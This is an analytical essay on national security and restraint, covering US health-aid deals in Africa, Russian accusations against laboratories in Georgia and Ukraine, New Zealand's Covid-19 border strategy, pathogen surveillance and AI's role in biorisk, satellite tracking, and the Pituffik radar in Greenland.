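The United States left WHO on January 22, 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. In the order, Trump faulted WHO for its handling of Covid-19, for failing to reform, and for yielding to political influence from its members. He also objected to the size of American payments. By the time it left, the United States had shut down its main foreign aid agency, USAID, which used to help Congo find outbreaks and move samples to laboratories.

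Former officials think these cuts delayed the discovery of Ebola in 2026. Humanitarian funding for Congo fell from over $900 million in the last year of the Biden administration to $179 million the following year, according to Jeremy Konyndyk, who once ran USAID's disaster office. The International Rescue Committee (2026) reports that it had to cut its health work in Ituri, the province where the outbreak began, from five areas to two. The State Department denied that the changes to USAID had harmed the American response, and a senior official there called WHO "a little late". Atul Gawande, who led global health at USAID under Biden, called that criticism "the height of hypocrisy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

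Konyndyk himself said it was hard to be certain that the cuts caused the delay. The virus was rare, the local test could not detect it, and armed groups made the roads dangerous. But a poor province struggles to ship samples without outside money, and that part of the critics' case is convincing. It also suggests that "no one else will supply the protection" is sometimes true because a large supplier has stopped. A restrained actor that pays nothing and hopes others will run the clinics can end up with no warning.

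The United States has been replacing its old aid programs with agreements signed with one country at a time, which offer several years of health funding while the recipient gradually takes over the cost. Imray and Zimba (2026) found in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data* that at least nine African countries have also promised to send health data and specimens within five days of an American request. The United States can pass these to up to ten American nongovernmental organizations, which the agreements do not name. If a treatment results, the country that supplied the specimens may buy it only if funds are available and the United States has already met its own needs.

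The American case is that taxpayers who fund another country's health system should get prompt warning in return. Five days is a short deadline, and the Congolese outbreak shows why speed matters. The United States also didn't have to wait for WHO's members to agree on an annex. In *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*, Zimba (2026) reports that Mich Coker, the chargé d'affaires at the US embassy in Zambia, called a strong Zambian health system "a first line of defense" for both countries.

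Several African governments were not persuaded. Zimbabwe rejected its deal in February 2026. Its spokesman, Nick Mangwana, said the country would provide the raw materials for science with no assurance of getting the products in a crisis. Indonesia made much the same complaint in 2007. Mangwana added that the United States was offering no disease data of its own in return, according to *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026), a report by China's state news agency. Ghana refused in April. The draft agreement would have run for five years but covered 25 years of health records, and the head of Ghana's data protection commission said it amounted to handing the country's health data system to a foreign body.

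In September the United States announced that it had ended all health assistance to Zimbabwe. It also said it would phase out its support for HIV treatment in Namibia, which had reportedly rejected some of the same clauses, though neither government publicly linked the phase-out to the rejection. Zambia's agreement had stalled in May after the United States insisted on a minerals deal alongside it, but in October Zambia signed a health agreement that includes $1.52 billion of American money and does not require Zambia to share specimens.

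In Kenya, the resistance came through the courts. The government signed a health agreement with the United States in December 2025, and the High Court suspended it the same month. allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal let it proceed in October 2026 because a longer suspension might cut off patients' treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. In November the High Court ruled against the way Kenya's health minister had set up an American-backed Ebola quarantine site at a Kenyan air base, according to KELIN's *High Court Halts U.S.-Backed Ebola Facility* (2026). On December 8, KELIN reports, the High Court declared the health agreement and its attached data-sharing agreement unconstitutional, also because of how the government had gone about making them.

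These agreements all count as consented reach, but the consent was weaker than Panama's. Panama had its own herds to protect, whereas the African governments mainly wanted to keep their clinics open, and the United States was asking for samples in return for aid. Withdrawing aid from a country that refuses may also hurt American defenses, because a nurse at a clinic that treats HIV patients might notice a new disease.

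A restrained actor has less intrusive options. It can pay for laboratories through WHO, support an annex that gives hosts a share of the vaccines, and promise not to punish honest reports with travel bans. These give a host more reason to cooperate, though they don't guarantee that it will. They also spread the cost, which matters because each country is tempted to let others pay.

### How laboratories in Georgia and Ukraine became "weapons sites"

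A country that helps another detect dangerous pathogens also helps it handle them, which can look threatening to a rival. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States began paying former Soviet states to secure or destroy weapons left on their territory. The program later expanded to pathogen collections and diagnostic laboratories. In Ukraine, it spent about $200 million from 2005 onward and supported 46 laboratories, clinics and other sites. In Georgia, it built the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Tbilisi. The center opened in 2011, and Georgia's disease control agency now runs it.

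Both host governments agreed to the work, but the US Department of Defense paid for it. Russian officials have long described the laboratories as part of a secret weapons program around Russia's borders. In 2018 a Russian general, Igor Kirillov, suggested that people who had died during a hepatitis C treatment program in Georgia were victims of experiments with a lethal agent. Georgia denied it and invited foreign experts to visit the Lugar Center. That November, 22 experts from 17 countries toured the building, questioned the staff and found nothing inconsistent with peaceful work. Russia declined Georgia's invitation to take part.

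The accusations became much more prominent after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia said that Ukrainian laboratories had hurriedly destroyed samples of dangerous pathogens to hide a weapons program. WHO said it had advised Ukraine to destroy such pathogens so that shelling could not release them. Destroying the samples fits both explanations, so it is poor evidence for either. Russia also pointed to research on diseases in migratory birds, which it said could carry infections across the border. Such research is a standard way to track avian influenza.

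Russia took its claims to the UN Security Council in March 2022. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the council that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine. The UN had no mandate to investigate the claims on its own initiative.

Russia then turned to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. The treaty has no inspectors, but Article V provides for consultation. Its member countries met in Geneva in August and September 2022 to hear Russia's questions and the American and Ukrainian answers, but they did not agree on a finding. In the autumn Russia filed a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI, which no country had used before, and asked for a commission to investigate. On November 2 Russia and China voted for the commission, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members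 abstained.

The abstentions don't mean that ten countries believed Russia, or that the council had cleared Ukraine. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a weapons program, and the experts who visited the Georgian laboratory found none there. But no international body inspected the Ukrainian sites and published a verdict, so Russia could keep saying its questions were unanswered.

The Biological Weapons Convention makes such disputes hard to settle because it bans pathogens in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may keep anthrax to check its diagnostic tests, but a weapons program could start from the same vial. Jervis expected warning systems to be easy to recognize as defensive. Radars usually are, but disease laboratories are less clearly so because outsiders have to judge the purpose of the work as well as the equipment.

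Suspicious governments can also cite past abuses. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons program partly inside a nominally civilian organization, and continued it after joining the treaty. In 2011 the CIA used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. Militants there later attacked polio vaccinators, whom they accused of spying. During Indonesia's dispute over flu samples, Supari suggested that the United States might use the samples to make weapons, and Indonesia later ended the work of a US Navy medical laboratory in Jakarta.

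A restrained actor could avoid some of this suspicion by paying for foreign laboratories through a health ministry or WHO instead of its armed forces. It could also publish the research, leave the samples with the host country, and arrange regular visits by experts from unfriendly countries. Georgia's open day probably reassured governments that were unsure about the Lugar Center. It could do little to reassure Russia, which was invited but did not attend.

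## Protecting a population from infection at home

New Zealand went further than almost any other democracy in fighting Covid-19 from inside its own borders. In March 2020 its government set out to eliminate the disease by keeping infected travelers out of the community and ending any outbreaks that still occurred. Most countries only tried to slow the spread enough for hospitals to cope. New Zealand is a rich, remote island country of about five million people, which makes it a favorable test of defense at home.

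### Closing the border

New Zealand found its first case on February 28, 2020. On March 25, with close to 300 confirmed cases, the government ordered people to stay at home (Lawley, Grant and colleagues, *Rapid Response to SARS-CoV-2 in Aotearoa New Zealand*, 2021). It had already closed the border to nearly all foreigners, and it kept the strictest border controls for 709 days.

The lockdown quickly reduced transmission in the largest cluster of cases. Each infected person had been infecting about seven others, but within a week the average was 0.2, according to *Genomic epidemiology reveals transmission patterns and dynamics of SARS-CoV-2*. An outbreak shrinks when this number is below one.

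Citizens and residents could still come home, but they had to spend 14 days in a guarded hotel and take several tests. The hotels took in almost 230,000 travelers and detected more than 4,600 infections, or about one traveler in 50, according to MBIE (2022), the ministry that ran them. Some infections still spread from the hotels into the community. One traveler completed the 14 days, tested negative twice and then fell ill with Covid-19 in the community. *Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 during Border Quarantine* describes how investigators traced the chain of infection through an international flight, a domestic flight and a probable case of airborne spread between people who had no direct contact. Contact tracing and short lockdowns contained such spread for more than a year.

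In August 2021 health officials in New Zealand found one person who had the more contagious Delta variant and no obvious link to the border. The country locked down again, but the virus was already spreading undetected. By early October the government had switched from trying to eliminate the virus to trying to suppress it, according to *Genomic epidemiology of Delta SARS-CoV-2 during transition from elimination to suppression*.

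### Deaths compared with other countries

Researchers usually compare countries by excess mortality, the number of deaths above what they would expect without a pandemic. In New Zealand it was negative at first, probably because the restrictions also stopped influenza. De Nicola and Kauermann (2023), in *Estimating excess mortality in high-income countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, put deaths there 8.7 percent below the expected number in 2020 and 5.7 percent below in 2021. *Lessons learned and lessons missed* gives a drop of 3 to 6 percent for the pandemic's first year in New Zealand, Australia and Iceland, compared with a rise of at least 20 percent in the United States.

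Those figures leave out the period after New Zealand reopened. About 26 people had died of Covid-19 there by late August 2021. The total has since reached an estimated 5,500, according to *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the second report of the NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned. Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2025), in *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*, found excess mortality of 2.0 percent for 2020 to 2023, or about 2,850 deaths, while many similar countries had close to 10 percent. At 10 percent, New Zealand would have had about 14,000 excess deaths, roughly 11,000 more than it did. MBIE's statement that quarantine saved "tens of thousands of lives" looks high by this measure, though it could be right if the alternative was an epidemic that nobody tried to control.

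For 2020 to 2022 alone, Plank and colleagues estimate about 900 excess deaths, too few to distinguish from zero. The estimate ranges from 1,100 fewer deaths than expected to 1,700 more, depending on which earlier years are used as the baseline.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the border. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, compared 193 countries and territories over 2020 and 2021. The five that clearly aimed at elimination (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while the rest had 166.5 more than expected. Longer closures went with fewer deaths among islands that closed their borders completely, but not elsewhere. This relationship was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for government corruption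 in the 19 islands with data. Competent governments may have closed their borders for longer and also done other things well.

Iceland and Norway support that reading. Iceland never fully closed to European tourists, and Norway has a long land border, but neither had a detectable rise in deaths in the first year. Some of Norway's deaths came later. *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports 88 excess deaths per 100,000 people there in 2022.

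A large epidemic can still follow elimination. Hong Kong kept deaths very low through 2021 and then had a large Omicron epidemic in 2022, as Xin, Law and colleagues describe in *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths* (2025). Many of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated, but New Zealand had used the time gained by elimination to vaccinate most of its people.

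### What it cost

The government set aside NZ$1.73 billion to run the quarantine hotels until June 2022, according to Newshub's *Shielded from COVID-19* (2021). If it spent all of that, each infection caught at the border cost about NZ$375,000. One missed infection could start an outbreak like the Delta outbreak, which may justify what seems a high price.

Supporting people during lockdowns cost far more. Wage subsidies alone came to NZ$18 billion, according to interest.co.nz's *Covid inquiry credits early response for saving lives*. The inquiry found that around half of the Covid fund of about NZ$60 billion went to things not directly related to the pandemic, such as infrastructure and school lunches, though critics often cite the whole amount.

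Boyd and colleagues found no consistent relationship between border closures and economic growth. But among the richest third of countries, those with the longest closures grew the least, so New Zealand's example may not reassure finance ministers elsewhere.

Some of the burden fell on New Zealanders abroad, because there were fewer hotel rooms than people who wanted to return. The Office of the Ombudsman (2022) received more than 270 complaints about how the government allocated the rooms, and MBIE conceded that some people "in extremely challenging circumstances" could not get one. The inquiry judged the response effective overall but too slow to adapt to new variants. It also recommended that governments present elimination as temporary from the start, because the strategy is hard to end.

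### What New Zealand took from abroad

On January 7, 2020, New Zealand's health ministry warned doctors about 44 cases of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. New Zealand's own first case came 52 days later. The Ministry of Health's *National Advisory* (2020) shows that all the ministry's information came from WHO, Chinese officials and the press.

Chinese scientists shared the genetic sequence of SARS-CoV-2 on January 10, 2020, and a German group published a test a week later, according to *SARS-CoV-2 a novel deadly virus in a globalised world*. A laboratory in Dunedin, New Zealand, decided on January 23 to build its own test. It had no virus to check the test against, so it ordered synthetic copies of two viral genes, made from the published sequence. The test was ready for patients in the week of March 13, when the first three cases appeared in the South Island. A national laboratory already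 had a test running by January 31, according to ESR's *Test to detect novel coronavirus available in New Zealand* (2020). Scientists in Melbourne grew the virus and sent genetic material from it to New Zealand for checking tests, according to Murdoch and French's *COVID-19* (2020).

New Zealand needed the vaccines most of all. It relied mainly on the Pfizer vaccine, which saved an estimated 6,650 lives there between January 2022 and June 2023, according to a Public Health Expert Briefing by University of Otago researchers. Without a vaccine, the government would have had to choose between keeping the border closed indefinitely and letting the virus into a population with almost no immunity.

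None of this required New Zealand to watch or act in another country. Other people found the outbreak and published what they learned, and New Zealand bought the vaccines. But this kind of home defense still depends on foreign scientists sharing their findings and foreign factories selling their products. Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues write in *Covid-19 Inquiry* that the country is "almost entirely dependent" on international sources for pandemic vaccines and protective equipment.

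### Finding an infection without foreign warning

A country can look for imported diseases at its airports. In a CDC program, arriving travelers volunteer nasal swabs, and a laboratory tests them in batches and sequences any virus it finds. In its first months, in 2021 and early 2022, the program reported the first US case of one Omicron subvariant and the first North American case of another. The program needs no foreign government's permission, but it misses anyone who declines a swab or was infected too recently to test positive.

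Testing aircraft wastewater does not require volunteers. In the summer of 2022, the agency tested toilet waste from flights arriving in New York from Europe and found the Covid-19 virus in about 80 percent of samples. One sample can cover a whole flight, though it misses passengers who did not use the toilet. St-Onge and colleagues (2025) estimated that 10 to 20 well-placed airports around the world could give useful early warning of a new pandemic. Most of those airports would be in other countries, so a restrained actor would have to join a shared network or accept less warning.

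Domestic sewage can reveal an outbreak that did not come through an airport. A laboratory can run a targeted test for a known virus. To find an unknown one, it has to sequence a huge number of genetic fragments from the sewage and search them for something that shouldn't be there. The number of people who must be infected before the virus can be detected depends mainly on how much of it ends up in sewage.

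Suppose a laboratory reads a billion fragments a week from a city of one million and needs ten fragments of a new virus to recognize it. The table shows how many people would have to catch the virus in a single week. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Virus's share of fragments when 1% of people catch it in a week | New infections needed that week |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
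| 1 in 100 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100,000 |

In the second row, if infections double every five days, about 1,600 people will have caught the virus by the end of the week in which it becomes detectable. If the laboratory needs another week to produce a result, the total will be over 4,200. Reading twice as many fragments halves the number of infections needed for detection but roughly doubles the cost of sequencing.

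Hospitals might be better at detecting a disease that quickly makes people very ill. If 2 percent of those 1,600 people needed intensive care, doctors could have more than 30 strange cases to report. Sequencing sewage is most valuable for detecting a virus that spreads for a long time before anyone falls seriously ill, as HIV did. It is less promising for respiratory viruses that leave little trace in sewage.

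### Respirators, filters and ultraviolet light

Physical protection works against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet, so a country can start using it before it has a genetic sequence, a test or a vaccine.

An N95 respirator filters out at least 95 percent of very small test particles. Air leaks around the edges, so US workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted one reduces what the wearer breathes in by only 90 percent. Protection across a population is much weaker, because people don't wear masks all the time. In a large trial in Bangladesh, villages that received surgical masks and encouragement to wear them had about 11 percent fewer symptomatic infections than other villages. But mask-wearing rose only to about 42 percent, and surgical masks fit less tightly than respirators. The Otago researchers think New Zealand was slow to adopt respirators and that this may have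 made the Delta outbreak harder to control.

Stockpiling lets a country protect its population with imported products, provided it buys them in time. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, but officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Reusable respirators would make a stockpile last longer, because a worker can use one for months by changing the filters.

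Air filters protect people without requiring them to do anything. In a room where ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, a purifier that cleans the equivalent of four more roomfuls an hour cuts the steady level of airborne virus by two-thirds. In a CDC experiment, two purifiers in a conference room similarly reduced exposure to simulated exhaled particles by up to 65 percent, and by up to 90 percent when everyone also wore masks. Purifiers help less when two people are talking face to face.

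Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, kills airborne germs but hardly penetrates living skin, so lamps can run while people are in the room. In a room-sized chamber, it cut airborne bacteria by 98 percent, as much as 184 extra air changes an hour would have (Eadie et al., 2022). The lamps produce some ozone, and researchers have less evidence on decades of exposure than on a few hours.

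There is much less evidence that such lamps prevent illness. In an Australian trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in homes for older people, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) found no significant reduction in respiratory infections on their main measure, although another analysis suggested a drop of about 12 percent. Residents also spend time in rooms without lamps. Lamps or filters in offices and schools would have the same limitation, since people would still infect their families at home.

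Imperfect measures could still stop an epidemic when combined. If each infected person would normally infect three others, a country has to prevent just over two-thirds of those infections, and it doesn't matter much which measures prevent them. For a disease as contagious as measles, with perhaps 15 infections per case, it would have to prevent more than 93 percent. Respirators and filters are unlikely to prevent that many without lockdowns or a vaccine.

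### What AI changes

AI could help attackers make a pathogen and help defenders find and treat one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public experiment on whether AI could help attackers, a randomized trial. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half had only the internet, while the rest could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

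Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), not a meaningful difference. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells and tended to get further through the other procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In one task, the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices struggled to get accurate answers from them.

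The result is somewhat reassuring about those models and those users, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. A later analysis by Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better able to notice a wrong answer.

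The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and AI developers have since become more worried. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help with known weapons. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A developer's caution doesn't show that a novice can succeed in a laboratory, but because the trial used older models, it can't show that today's are safe. It would be worth repeating with current models.

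AI can help search sewage for unfamiliar genetic sequences. METAGENE-1, a model released in 2025, was trained on more than 1.5 trillion letters of genetic code from wastewater. In benchmark tests, it did well at telling human pathogens from other material. This could reduce the work of sorting suspicious fragments from harmless ones, but the model can't find a virus that left no fragments in the sample.

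AI may also improve vaccines, though a quicker first design would not have saved much time in 2020. Moderna had a design within days, but the first Western authorization of a Covid-19 vaccine came almost 11 months after China shared the virus's sequence. Clinical trials and manufacturing took most of that time. AI would help more by predicting how a virus will change, so that a vaccine stays effective longer. Thadani and colleagues (2023) built a model called EVEscape using only information available before the pandemic. About half of the mutations it ranked highest in a key part of the virus later appeared. A country that wanted vaccines sooner would still need volunteers for trials and a factory ready to start production.

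### When the outbreak starts at home

New Zealand's strategy worked because the epidemic started somewhere else. The government had more than ten weeks between issuing its first advisory and closing the border, and few enough travelers arrived at the hotels that they could be tested. An attacker who released a pathogen in Auckland would have removed both advantages. Foreign doctors would have had nothing to report, and closing the border would mainly have protected other countries.

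Baker and colleagues cite engineered pathogens as a reason for New Zealand to prepare to close its border quickly. Closing the border makes sense if a pathogen is released overseas, especially one much deadlier than Covid-19. It helps far less if the attacker is already in the country, as the sender of the American anthrax letters was in 2001.

Lockdowns would still help. The first one in 2020 worked against a virus that was already spreading in the community, and a government could also try to seal off one region. But someone would have to detect the outbreak first, which is a reason to test sewage and to equip hospital laboratories to investigate infections they can't identify. Essential workers would also need respirators from the first day, before anyone had identified the pathogen.

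If a pathogen were released in many countries at once, foreign supplies would be at risk too. In 2020 China was hit first and the rest of the world could learn from it, but in a simultaneous attack every government would be working out how to respond while bidding for the same masks and vaccines. Some exporters would probably keep what they made. Foreign scientists would still be useful, since the first laboratory to sequence the pathogen could help all the others. A country that had already stockpiled supplies and cleaned its indoor air could wait more safely for foreign help.

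## Tracking satellites and missiles from other countries' soil

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about 15 times a day, and no country can track it the whole way from its own land. Its operator needs to know what is in its path, since objects in low orbit can collide at more than ten kilometers per second. Armed forces also want to know whether a rival's satellite is approaching one of theirs. This knowledge of where objects in orbit are, what they are doing and where they are going is called space situational awareness.

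In 2025 the European Space Agency said surveillance networks were tracking about 40,000 objects in orbit, about 11,000 of them working satellites. It also estimated that there were more than 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than a centimeter, which is big enough to wreck a satellite. Most of these pieces are too small to track.

### What one site can see

A line from a tracking site along the horizon to a satellite touches the Earth at the site, so it is perpendicular to the Earth's radius there. If the satellite is at altitude h and R is the Earth's radius (about 6,370 km), then cos a = R/(R + h), where a is the angle between the site and the satellite, measured at the Earth's center. A satellite at that altitude is above the horizon only if it is within this angle of the site. The region beneath all such positions covers (1 − cos a)/2 of the Earth's surface.

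| Altitude | Example | Radius of the patch, along the ground | Share of Earth's surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | Many imaging satellites | 2,450 km | 3.6% |
| 1,200 km | A long-range missile at its highest point | 3,640 km | 7.9% |
| 20,200 km | GPS satellites | 8,460 km | 38% |

A satellite at 500 km that passes directly over a sensor is in view for less than 12 minutes of its 95-minute orbit. In practice the time is shorter, because hills and thick air obstruct the view near the horizon. A radar that can't detect anything lower than 10 degrees above the horizon can detect satellites at that altitude over only 1.5 percent of the Earth's surface.

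Despite these figures, one site can still track many low satellites. The Earth turns beneath their orbits, so most of them eventually pass over any given country, and between passes they mostly follow a predictable path. France has kept its own catalog of low satellites since 2005 with GRAVES, a radar on French soil. But a country that relies on one site has to wait for the next pass to discover that a satellite has changed course or broken up. Low satellites that stay close to the equator also never come into view from France.

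Waiting does not help with the geostationary belt, a ring about 35,800 km above the equator where satellites orbit once a day and so stay above the same spot. Many communications and missile-warning satellites are there. The angle a is about 81 degrees at that height, so 162 degrees of the ring, or 45 percent, is visible from a site on the equator. Full coverage therefore takes three sites. If telescopes need the satellite to be at least 20 degrees above the horizon, only 34 percent is visible from each site, and even three perfectly spaced sites barely cover the ring.

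Few countries own land in the right places. American territory stretches from Puerto Rico to Guam, but by the same formula, adjusted for latitude, no site on it can see the part of the belt between about 15 and 64 degrees east, above central and eastern Africa and the western Indian Ocean. France could watch the whole ring from French Guiana, Réunion and New Caledonia, which it still has because it once had an empire. A restrained actor with no such leftovers needs a host, a partner or a satellite of its own. (For a civilization watching across interstellar distances, the delay would matter more than the horizon.)

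### How countries pool their sensors

The United States has the largest known tracking network, and much of it is in other countries. Its Space Fence radar is on Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, close enough to the equator that almost every satellite in low orbit comes into view. The US military also moved a large telescope from New Mexico to Western Australia, where it can observe a part of the geostationary belt that it couldn't see before.

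Unlike telescopes, radar works by day and through cloud, but its echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance. An object in the geostationary belt returns an echo about 26 million times weaker than it would at 500 km, so a radar that can track low satellites may not detect anything in much higher orbits.

In December 2023 the United States, Britain and Australia announced a joint program, the Deep-space Advanced Radar Capability, to build radars for these distances. Each site combines many large dishes to pick up the faint echoes. Each country is to host one of the three sites, the fewest that can cover the belt. Australia's is in the west of the country, and Britain's is planned for Pembrokeshire in Wales, where some residents have campaigned against the dishes. The governments aimed to have all three sites working by the end of the decade.

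In the European Union, 15 member states pool data from their own radars and telescopes. Germany runs the shared database. French and Spanish centers warn satellite operators of possible collisions, and an Italian center handles objects that are breaking up or falling back to Earth. No member has to station anyone abroad to benefit from the others' sensors. But most of these sensors are in Europe, which limits their view of the geostationary belt above the Pacific.

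A small country can get a good deal of tracking data without its own sensors abroad. The US military publishes the orbits of most objects it tracks and warns satellite operators, including foreign ones, of close approaches for free. Companies sell more detailed tracking. LeoLabs, an American firm, has radars in several countries, including one in New Zealand that opened in 2019. The same year, New Zealand's space agency began using the company's data to check that satellites launched from the country were where their permits required them to be. These services are probably enough for a government that only wants to avoid collisions.

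Shared tracking data is less dependable for military purposes because suppliers leave some objects out. The American public catalog omits the orbits of secret American satellites. In 2007, French officials said that GRAVES, a radar in France, had found 20 to 30 objects in low orbit that were missing from the catalog. They wanted to use the finding to persuade the United States to stop publishing the orbits of French military satellites. GRAVES could not replace the American network, but it let France check the network's data and gave France something to bargain with.

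### Satellites that inspect other satellites

A country can also put its sensors in orbit, where it needs no host. Canada's Sapphire, a small satellite launched in 2013, uses a telescope to track objects in high orbits. It watches from a distance, as a telescope on the ground would, so few governments have reason to object.

Some satellites move close to others to observe them. In 2014 the United States launched the first of a series of satellites that patrol near the geostationary belt and can approach other satellites to inspect them. The Russian satellite Luch-Olymp has parked beside several commercial and military satellites. In 2018 France's defense minister, Florence Parly, accused Russia of using it to try to intercept communications from a French-Italian military satellite, and called that espionage.

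Inspection satellites alarm people more than ground radars do because the abilities they need for inspection could also be used to attack. A radar in Australia passes Jervis's test for a defensive weapon because it can't move. An inspector needs fuel, precise steering and the ability to match another satellite's orbit, which would also let it ram that satellite or jam it at close range. In 2022 the Chinese satellite Shijian-21 towed a dead navigation satellite out of the geostationary belt. That was useful, but the same maneuver could remove a working satellite.

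A nearby inspector also gives the satellite's owner less warning. At ten meters per second, an inspector 50 km away takes about 83 minutes to arrive, but one a kilometer away takes 100 seconds, so the owner can't wait to see what it will do. The question of consent has no obvious answer, because nobody owns the orbit and the inspector's operator doesn't have to ask the satellite's owner. A restrained actor could announce its approaches in advance and keep its distance, though it would get a poorer view.

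Ground radars can also worry other countries. In 2017 Russian aircraft flew a mock attack toward a radar at Vardø in Norway, near the Russian border, according to the head of Norway's military intelligence service. Norway says the radar tracks space objects and monitors the country's northern waters. Russia suspects it serves American missile defense, and outside observers cannot easily distinguish that use from the ones Norway describes.

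### What the Pituffik radar does

Pituffik Space Base, called Thule Air Base until 2023, is in northwestern Greenland, about 950 miles from the North Pole. Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark with some 57,000 people. The base's radar is one of five of its type. The Missile Defense Agency's *Upgraded Early Warning Radars, AN/FPS-132* (2016) lists the other four in Alaska, California, Massachusetts and England, so the United States keeps two of the five abroad.

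The radar has two fixed faces, each with 3,589 antenna elements, that together cover 240 degrees. It steers its beam electronically, within milliseconds. According to Buckley Space Force Base's *12th Space Warning Squadron*, a crew of three uses it around the clock to detect missiles that threaten the United States or Canada and to pass on data about them. The radar also tracks satellites. Satellites in polar orbits pass over the far north on every lap, so the radar at Pituffik has many more chances to track them than one near the equator would.

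The radar's location in Greenland matters most for tracking missiles. Greenland lies on the shortest path to North America from the parts of Russia that hold most of that country's long-range missiles, according to Farnsworth (2023), *U.S. modernizes Pituffik (Thule) Space Base for Arctic forward operations*. The radar can also detect missiles launched from submarines in the Arctic and North Atlantic, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Upgraded Early Warning Radars (UEWR)*.

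American satellites would normally detect a launch first, from the heat of the missile's engines. But the engines burn for only a few minutes, and the cold warhead then coasts through space, where those satellites have much more trouble detecting it. The radar detects the warhead, helps work out where it will land, and provides a second kind of evidence that the attack is real. That matters because a president might have to decide within minutes whether to retaliate.

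A radar at home would provide the same evidence later. The Massachusetts radar is about 3,900 km south of Pituffik. A missile that covers 10,000 km in half an hour would travel that distance in almost 12 minutes, so Pituffik could give up to that much more warning if the missile passed over both radars. The US military is building a fleet of low-orbit satellites to follow missiles throughout their flight, which may eventually reduce this advantage. A similar radar in northern Canada might also work, but it would need a host country too.

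Russia has reason to believe that radars of this type could help intercept missiles as well as warn of them. An official quoted by Edwards Air Force Base said they can supply data "that could be directly used for an intercept". A country that can shoot down missiles might strike first and hope to stop those its enemy has left to fire back. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty tried to limit this danger by allowing the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of their own territory, facing outward. When the United States replaced its old radar at Thule in the 1980s, the Soviets called it a violation. American officials answered that they were modernizing a radar older than the treaty. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

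### What the 1951 agreement allows

The United States first built bases in Greenland during the Second World War, after Germany had occupied Denmark. In 1951, the United States and Denmark replaced their wartime arrangement with the agreement reprinted in *The Defence of Greenland*. Under it, they jointly choose "defense areas" based on NATO plans. In the areas it runs, the United States may build what it needs, station troops and control the movement of ships and aircraft, all without paying rent. American aircraft may also fly over and land anywhere in Greenland, unless the two governments agree on restrictions.

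Denmark keeps sovereignty over the areas, and both flags fly there. The agreement lasts as long as the North Atlantic Treaty, and both sides must consent to any change. A 2004 amendment, which Greenland's own government also signed, requires the United States to consult and inform Denmark and Greenland before any significant change to its operations, according to the US Department of State's *Agreement between the United States of America and Denmark* (2004).

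These generous terms troubled the Danes at the time. Denmark's chief negotiator, quoted by the journalist Dave Roos, said the American draft gave the impression "that we have practically sold Greenland to the United States". Greenlanders had no part in the talks. In 1953 the Danish authorities moved the Inughuit people living near the base to a new settlement more than 100 km away, and Danish courts later awarded them compensation.

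The United States did not always respect even these loose terms. In the late 1950s and 1960s, it worked on a secret plan to put nuclear missiles under the ice at Camp Century without Denmark's knowledge, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Sovereignty Not for Sale*. Denmark had agreed to a base but not to everything that happened there, and it had little means of finding out.

At the height of the Cold War, the United States had 17 installations and more than 10,000 personnel in Greenland. Today it has only Pituffik, with about 150 military personnel (Barsoe and Jeppesen 2026, *Greenland welcomes US military pact but trust still shaky*). The United States closed the other bases as it needed them less, not because Denmark forced it to.

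### The demand for ownership

President Trump proposed buying Greenland in 2019 and revived the idea around the start of his second term in January 2025, when he declined to rule out force. That March, Vice President JD Vance visited Pituffik and accused Denmark of neglecting the island's security. Trump made the fullest case for ownership on January 21, 2026, in a speech in Davos transcribed by the World Economic Forum (2026). He argued that only the United States was strong enough to secure Greenland, that missiles would fly over it in a war, and that he needed it for Golden Dome, his planned missile defense system. He also said Denmark had spent less than 1 percent of the $200 million it promised in 2019 for the island's defense.

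None of this explains why hosting would not be enough. Trump said "You can't defend it on a lease", arguing that a lease is not fully defensible in law and that nobody would want to fight for one.
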